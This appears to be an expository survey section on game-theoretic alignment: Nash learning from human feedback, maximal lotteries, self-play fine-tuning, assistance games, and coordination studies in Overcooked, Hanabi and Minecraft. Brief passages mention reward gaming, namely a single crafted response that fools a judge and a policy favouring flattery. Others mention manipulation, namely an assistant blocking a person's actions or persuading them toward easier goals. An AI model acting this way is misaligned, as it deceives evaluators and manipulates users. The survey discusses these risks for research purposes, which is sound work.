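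Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that some reward model can match every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. They also prove that with three or more judges, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Their proof assumes that people rank answers partly at random and that no answer is overwhelmingly better than the rest. With enough answers, many will then be nearly tied, so a cycle is not surprising and may not involve the answers that matter. Cycles can also arise when a language model does the judging. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) discusses models that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and suggests that they may be switching between several consistent rankings.

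### The equilibrium of the preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model that takes two answers and predicts which one people will prefer. Two policies then compete to write the preferred answer. If π's answers win with probability P(π beats π′), the other policy's payoff is 1 minus that, so the game is constant-sum. It is also symmetric, since both players have the same options. The solution is

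π\* = the policy that maximises, over π, the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

No other policy can beat π\* more than half the time on average.

The lending example is a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors. A beats B by 30 points (65 − 35), B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 20. In a three-way cycle like this, each answer's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the policy gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against an opponent who always answers A, the policy loses 30 points when it answers B and gains 20 when it answers C, which averages 0.2 × (−30) + 0.3 × 20 = 0. An opponent who always answers B or always answers C also averages zero against the policy.

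Voting theorists already knew this solution as a maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. Munos and colleagues add that the lottery is less sensitive than RLHF to small changes in the population. In their three-way example, making one group slightly smaller or larger than the others switches RLHF completely from one answer to another, while the lottery's probabilities shift only slightly.

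### The connection with Stratego

Plain self-play can circle the equilibrium of such a game without settling. The method of Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD, prevents this by mixing some of the original model μ into the opponent. Each update has two steps:

1. Form the opponent m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Set the new policy to π(y) ∝ m(y) × exp(η × P(y beats m)).

Here η is the step size and τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model gives A, B and C equally often, and the current policy gives them 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. If η is 1 and τ is 0.25, the opponent gives them 23%, 53% and 23% of the time. Against this opponent, A wins 56% of comparisons, B 52% and C 39%, so the new policy gives A 25%, B 54% and C 21% of the time. B's share has fallen from 60% to 54%, but it is still too high.

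The idea resembles the one behind DeepNash, DeepMind's program for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, report that it won 42 of 50 ranked games against human players without searching ahead. To stop self-play from cycling, they changed each player's reward to

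reward − η log(π/π_reg) + η log(π′/π_reg),

where π_reg is a reference policy, π′ is the opponent and η is here the strength of the penalty. Nash learning uses the same expression with the preference probability as the reward and the original model as the reference. One player's penalty is the other's bonus, so the game stays constant-sum, unlike the debate and attacker–defender games in which penalties and bonuses went to only one side.

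DeepNash trains until its policy stabilises, makes that policy the new reference and repeats, so in theory it approaches an equilibrium of the original game. Nash-MD instead keeps the original model as its reference and converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, which suits developers who want to stay close to a model they already trust. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a later method that reaches an equilibrium of the game without the penalty.

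Judging by the papers, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* is closely related to the Stratego work, though not a direct copy of it. Rémi Munos, Mark Rowland and Bilal Piot worked on both. The Nash paper lists the Stratego work among related methods, and its convergence proof uses a lemma from a 2020 paper by Munos and others on games with hidden information. The proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of every answer separately, which isn't true of a language model.

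### Self-play without a board

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use a simpler update in which the opponent is just the current policy:

new π(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(η × P(y beats π)).

Answers that win more than half their comparisons become more likely. After T rounds, a mixture of all the policies so far is within about 1/√T of equilibrium, but the theorem does not guarantee this for the latest policy. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds a possible source of instability in a related form of self-play and proposes a way to stabilise it.

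Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, instead trains a model to match human answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, say that AlphaGo Zero and its predecessors inspired the method. An earlier copy of the model writes answers to prompts that humans have already answered, and a new copy learns to tell the two apart by making the human answers more likely. The new copy then becomes the opponent and writes the answers for the next round. Over several rounds, this raised a small model's average score on a set of standard tests from 58.14 to 63.16. Training stops helping once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the human ones. AlphaGo Zero had no such limit because it learned from the results of its games.

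### Does the game improve the answers?

Munos and colleagues compared several opponents on a summarisation task, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against an RLHF model |
|---|---|
| The original model | 14.8% |
| The current policy | 48.9% |
| A mixture, with a weight of 12.5% on the original | 59.8% |

They warn that the comparison with RLHF isn't entirely fair, since the two methods used different learned preference models. The policy in the last row also beat all 13 others in the test, so its advantage may have come from a better choice of opponent rather than from handling cycles.

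*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful recent test of a Nash-style method, a replication of Direct Nash Optimization from 2024. The researchers measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4o's, after correcting for length. Three rounds of training raised the win rate from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. These are large gains, but each comes from a single run, and GPT-4o supplied example answers, rated the training data and judged the results. Without the example answers, the score was several points lower.

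It is also unclear how much the game contributed. The practical version asks a model to rate each answer individually, then trains on pairs whose ratings are far apart. These ratings can't represent cyclic preferences, so the method again relies on the single score that Nash learning was meant to remove. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's guarantees don't carry over to the practical version. They also cite SimPO, which uses no game and reached 44.7% with a similar model on the standard version of the test. The results aren't directly comparable because the judge and opponent differed, but SimPO's result shows that a high score doesn't require game theory.

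Image models provide some further evidence. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that, on all five automatic measures, a Nash-style method beat the original model more often than a standard preference method did. The standard method's win rates against the original model were already between 60.0% and 82.5%.

### Preferred by whom, and how much?

Nash learning defines the payoffs so that one policy's gain is the other's loss, and an equilibrium policy is preferred to any rival at least half the time. But this guarantee covers only the measured preferences. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a model that gave the same specially crafted response to every question scored 86.5% on the test used. If training took its payoffs from such a judge, that response could well be the equilibrium, and finding the equilibrium more accurately would then make the policy worse.

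A human judge avoids that trick but may still prefer flattery to an unwelcome truth. In debate, the opponent has a reason to point out the problem, but in the preference game it only offers another answer, so the method is little help where people can't judge answers unaided. The policy may also never find the best answers. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) discusses a related method that can need exponentially more data when the policy trains only on its own answers and good ones are rare.

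Even accurate votes leave out how much people care. Suppose 51% of people value answer X at 1 and Y at 0.9, while the other 49% value X at 0 and Y at 0.9. If everyone votes for the answer they value more, the equilibrium policy always gives X, which has an average value of 0.51, compared with 0.9 for Y.

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences, has a partial reply. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that people choose less consistently when they care less. A person who values two answers at u(x) and u(y) picks x with probability

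1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

When β is 5, the mild majority in the example picks X 62% of the time, while the strong minority picks Y 99% of the time. Y then wins 68% of all comparisons, so the equilibrium policy always gives Y.

This doesn't recover everything. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a worst case in which it falls short of the best possible average value by a factor of at least

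(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For β equal to 5, the factor is 2.53, so people could get only about 39% of the value they might have had. Nash learning matches this limit. For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad, and it can grow exponentially with β when the policy has to stay close to an original model. This comparison is probably the best argument for treating preferences as a game, since it doesn't depend on cycles being common, but it does assume that people's inconsistency reflects how much they care, rather than tiredness or confusion.

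A second argument is about fairness. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) cites a proof that maximal lotteries are the only voting rule using chance that satisfies a version of Kenneth Arrow's axioms, conditions that no ordinary voting rule can meet in full. The rule also ignores exact duplicates of an answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates can still change the result, which matters because language models produce many paraphrases.

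A fair lottery can still give individuals bad results. In the lending example, the 35% who like A least would get it half the time. If a first choice is worth 1, a second 0.5 and a last 0, the lottery averages 0.50, while always giving B averages 0.55. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes instead that a policy should reflect each group's share of the population, which here would mean giving the three answers about 40%, 35% and 25% of the time.

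Better information about people might help more than a better voting rule. One comparison per person can't show whether a population is indifferent or split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough under certain conditions, and that the time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. They also describe systems that offer several answers or adapt to each user, so people who disagree don't have to share one policy, though adapting too closely could reinforce what users already believe. Assistance games make the person one of the players, rather than only a scorekeeper as in the preference game.

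## What changes when the learner must cooperate with a person?

In an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed such games as a formal definition of value alignment. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they act, isn't enough on its own, because a robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for the owner, not to want coffee itself.

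1. Chance sets the starting situation and θ, a parameter that describes what the person wants. Only the person sees θ, but both players know how likely each value is.
2. Both players see the current situation s and choose actions, aᴴ for the human and aᴿ for the robot.
3. Both receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) and see what the other did. The situation changes and they choose again, but θ stays the same.

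In debate, the critic has a reason to expose the proposer's mistakes because their rewards are opposed. In an assistance game, the person and the robot share the same reward, so the person does better by teaching and the robot does better by learning, although neither earns a separate reward for it. The robot doesn't gain by deceiving the person, because the reward depends on what the person wants, not on whether they approve.

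Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use office supplies to illustrate how a person can teach a robot. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, someone working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that saw this would probably make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.8. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that the two are worth about the same and make 50 of each, for a total value of 51. The person's own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more. Acting like an expert is therefore not always the best way to show a robot what one wants.

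Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker. The robot only has to keep track of the situation and how likely each θ is. But this pair is the best the person and robot could do if they agreed on a plan before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave to future work the case where several plans are equally good and nobody has agreed on one.

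### Left or right

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and can pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. The table shows each driver's payoff.

| | Person keeps left | Person keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Machine keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Machine keeps right | 0 | 1 |

Both players keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Self-play will settle on one of them, more or less by accident. If it settles on left, the machine scores 1 with a copy of itself and 0 with a person who keeps right.

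In Go, an opponent who departs from equilibrium can't hurt a player who sticks to it, but when payoffs are shared, a partner's departure hurts both. Suppose a machine and a person each keep left or right, and both score 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The machine can guarantee an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin, but then it averages only 1/2 even with a partner whose habits are obvious. If the person keeps left with probability q, always keeping left averages q and always keeping right averages 1 − q. To do better than a coin toss, the machine needs some information about q, which means it needs a model of the person.

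*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to show why expecting a human to play well is safe in competition but risky in cooperation. In the competitive game, the program picks a branch that guarantees it at least 3, and it gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative game, the program picks a branch worth 8 if the human plays well, but it gets 1, the worst result in the tree, when the human blunders.

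### Cooking with strangers

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens, some so cramped that the cooks easily got in each other's way. For each kitchen, they recorded about 16 games between people and trained two models to imitate the players, each on a separate half of the data. One model was the practice partner for an agent learning by PPO, and the other stood in for a human in the tests. Other agents learned by self-play or in a population of three.

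The agents trained without human data scored very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the stand-in human. With that partner, they struggled even to match a plain imitator, while the agent that had practised with a human model did much better. The researchers then tested the agents with 60 people recruited online. The agent with the human model beat the others in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. Its advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but only after the researchers removed 41 games that were broken or in which people seemed not to cooperate. With those games included, the advantage narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

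Some of the failures closely resembled the drivers' problem. In a ring-shaped kitchen, each self-play agent acted as if everyone would go the same way around, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with its human partner until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agent used only one of the two pots and stood waiting by it while its human partner filled the other.

### Training for an unknown partner

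Collecting human games is slow, so other researchers looked for ways to make self-play less dependent on private conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) begins with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, and two agents from separate training runs then match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one a stranger can single out.

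Other-play finds it by training each agent with a partner whose view of the game has been scrambled in ways that don't affect the score. If J is the average score and φ is a random relabelling, the policy should maximise

the average over φ of J(π, φ(π)).

Hu and colleagues applied this to Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Shuffling the names of the colours leaves the game unchanged. In some runs, the agents also had to predict whether each card was playable.

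| Training | Score with its training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

A developer could not have foreseen the 2.52 from the middle column. One self-play agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took this as an instruction to play the second card.

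Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points, so an agent's score with similar programs is a poor guide to how well it plays with people.

Other-play can't help the two drivers, because left and right are interchangeable and every policy scores 1/2 on average. Real drivers know which country they are in, and so which side to use. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude such shared context, but people rely on it constantly. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) restores some of it by training agents to attend to the same prominent objects, and reports better results with unknown partners than other-play alone.

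Another approach trains an agent with a population of other agents, as a league does, but uses them as partners instead of opponents. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with several self-play agents and with copies saved earlier in their training, which play less well. When paired with people, it scored higher than both a self-play agent and an agent trained with a human model. This seems to weaken the case for human data, but only when everyone wants the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, so every agent in such a population makes it. When a human partner wanted to cook tomato soup, an agent trained with that population spoiled the plan, because its varied partners had taught it many ways to pursue the official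 score but not how to pursue a preference that the score left out.

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, since habits that suit only one kitchen would be useless in the others. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) found that agents trained this way do cooperate with new partners, including people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, show that training in varied environments doesn't remove private conventions. In a game where both players must go to the same one of two goals, self-play with varied locations did only about half as well as their method when the partner and locations were both new.

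Their method varies both the kitchens and the partners. It trains six self-play agents across many random kitchens, keeps early and late copies of each, and then trains a new agent to play with all of them and to predict what will happen next. In a study with 73 people, this agent outscored five others, four of which had trained in the kitchen used for the test. Zhang and colleagues found that it had learned to estimate roughly how skilled its partner was, but not the partner's specific intentions. The study covered two kitchens and, as in most of this work, the agent knew the goal from the start.

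### AlphaZero as an assistant

In an assistance game the goal is hidden too, and until recently researchers could solve only tiny examples. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled these games up using the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house with help from an assistant that can't see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

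PPO, which had worked for Dota, failed here. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since an assistant might then stop the person from acting so it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero predicts the person's goal separately from choosing how to act on it. Like AlphaZero's network, its network suggests moves and estimates their value, but it also predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. MCTS uses these predictions to look ahead. It chooses the assistant's moves by the same rule as AlphaGo Zero, draws the person's moves from the prediction, and averages the reward over the possible plans. If the network gives a spot a 70% chance of being wood, placing wood there is worth 0.7 − 0.3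 = 0.4 points on average. At 40%, it is worth −0.2 points, so the assistant does better to wait and watch. Unlike in Go, values keep the same sign between turns, because what is good for one player is good for both.

With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158. The best version of PPO built 7%. Switching off the search after training made no difference, whereas AlphaGo Zero was much weaker without it. Search still helped during training by producing better targets.

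AssistanceZero doesn't use self-play, because a fixed model plays the person's side of the game. The researchers had to build that model. They compared eight such models with five real players recorded in 18 games. The table shows three of the models.

| Model of the person | Prediction error (lower is better) | House completed alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, playing to win | 6.85 | 100% |
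| Imitation of the recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The program that played best was a very poor model of a person, and assistants trained with such models were the least helpful. The model trained by imitation predicted single moves well, but its small mistakes accumulated. Combining imitation with search came closest to people overall, so Laidlaw and colleagues used that combination to train their final assistant.

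Sixteen people then built a house four times after a practice round: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated a human expert, and with a real expert (Micah Carroll, first author of the *Overcooked* study). They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Participants were impressed that it often removed the remaining wrong blocks after they broke one or two.

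This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but weaker evidence that they beat current training methods, because the imitating assistant learned from only nine games of expert help and there was no comparison with full RLHF. Participants could also see the finished house as a transparent blueprint, whereas people rarely know what they want in such detail.

### Objections to the hidden parameter

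The definition of an assistance game assumes a person who knows θ and plays their part well. Real people make mistakes, and few would think to choose an action because of what it tells the assistant about their preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn near-optimal strategies over repeated rounds, but the person would have to follow one of these methods. The more practical approach is to drop the assumption of good play and learn from data how people behave, as Carroll's and Laidlaw's groups did. The resulting models of people are still crude. In the *Overcooked* study, for example, people learned to work around the agent's habits during a game, but the model trained to imitate them couldn't.

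The objection that θ may not exist is harder to answer. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes real preferences as dependent on context, sometimes cyclic, and shaped by interaction. Dependence on context is manageable, because θ can in principle record what someone wants in every situation. But R cannot represent cyclic preferences, because it gives each outcome a single number, a restriction that Nash learning from human feedback was meant to remove. Preferences that change through interaction cause problems whether or not θ is fixed. A fixed θ gives the assistant no reason to talk someone into a goal that is easier to satisfy, but it also makes the assistant treat a considered change of mind as a mistake and keep serving the old goal. If θ can change, the assistant may gain by persuading the person to adopt an easier goal.

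Several people may also want different things. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply in this case, and that people may misrepresent their preferences to influence the robot in their favor. They study a version in which people show what they like by choosing it themselves, so misleading the robot means choosing something they like less. This weakens the incentive to mislead, but the payoffs are no longer fully shared.

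An assistant with a wrong model of the person can also learn the wrong values. Suppose an assistant repeatedly offers the same two options in the same order, and assumes that people pick the one they prefer 90% of the time. A user takes the first option three times out of habit. If the assistant started from even odds, it now puts the odds at 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1 that the user prefers that option, even though the choices carried no information about preference. More choices made from habit would only make it more confident. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes explicit that what a robot should conclude from one action depends on the person's entire strategy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

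### Can anyone simulate the user?

For chat assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that one language model could simulate the user, perhaps after training on real conversations, while another judges whether the assistant completed the task. The assistant could then train without people, as Go programs do. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds a game of this kind for assistants that ask clarifying questions. To make the test more realistic, the assistant's model of the user differs from the simulated user, though neither is a real person.

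Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) directly tested the assumption of free simulation in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user, which is the usual method. Another started from the same model but was trained on what real users wrote in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

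| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first |
|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing user, against untrained | 50.6% |
| Trained with user model from real data, against untrained | 58.1% |
| Trained with user model from real data, against role-playing user | 57.3% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score in conversations with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but produced no improvement that people could detect. The same happened in Hanabi, where agents scored 24 with their own partner but failed with others. Using a larger model to role-play the user didn't significantly help, but using a larger model trained on real users did. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) had also found that assistant models imitate users poorly, and that assistants perform worse when the simulated user is more realistic.

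On a separate test made from real conversations, the choice of simulated user made no significant difference for mathematics and programming. The difference was largest for creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points. Free simulation therefore seems to work best where a task has a right answer, and worst where success depends on a particular person's tastes.

Human data doesn't solve the problem either. Suh and colleagues note that a simulated user has to stay realistic as the assistant changes, but theirs learned from conversations with older chatbots. Nobody had recorded what the WildChat users wanted, so Suh and colleagues also had a language model read each conversation and guess. In Minecraft, the researchers could learn how goals lead to actions because they knew which house each player was trying to build.
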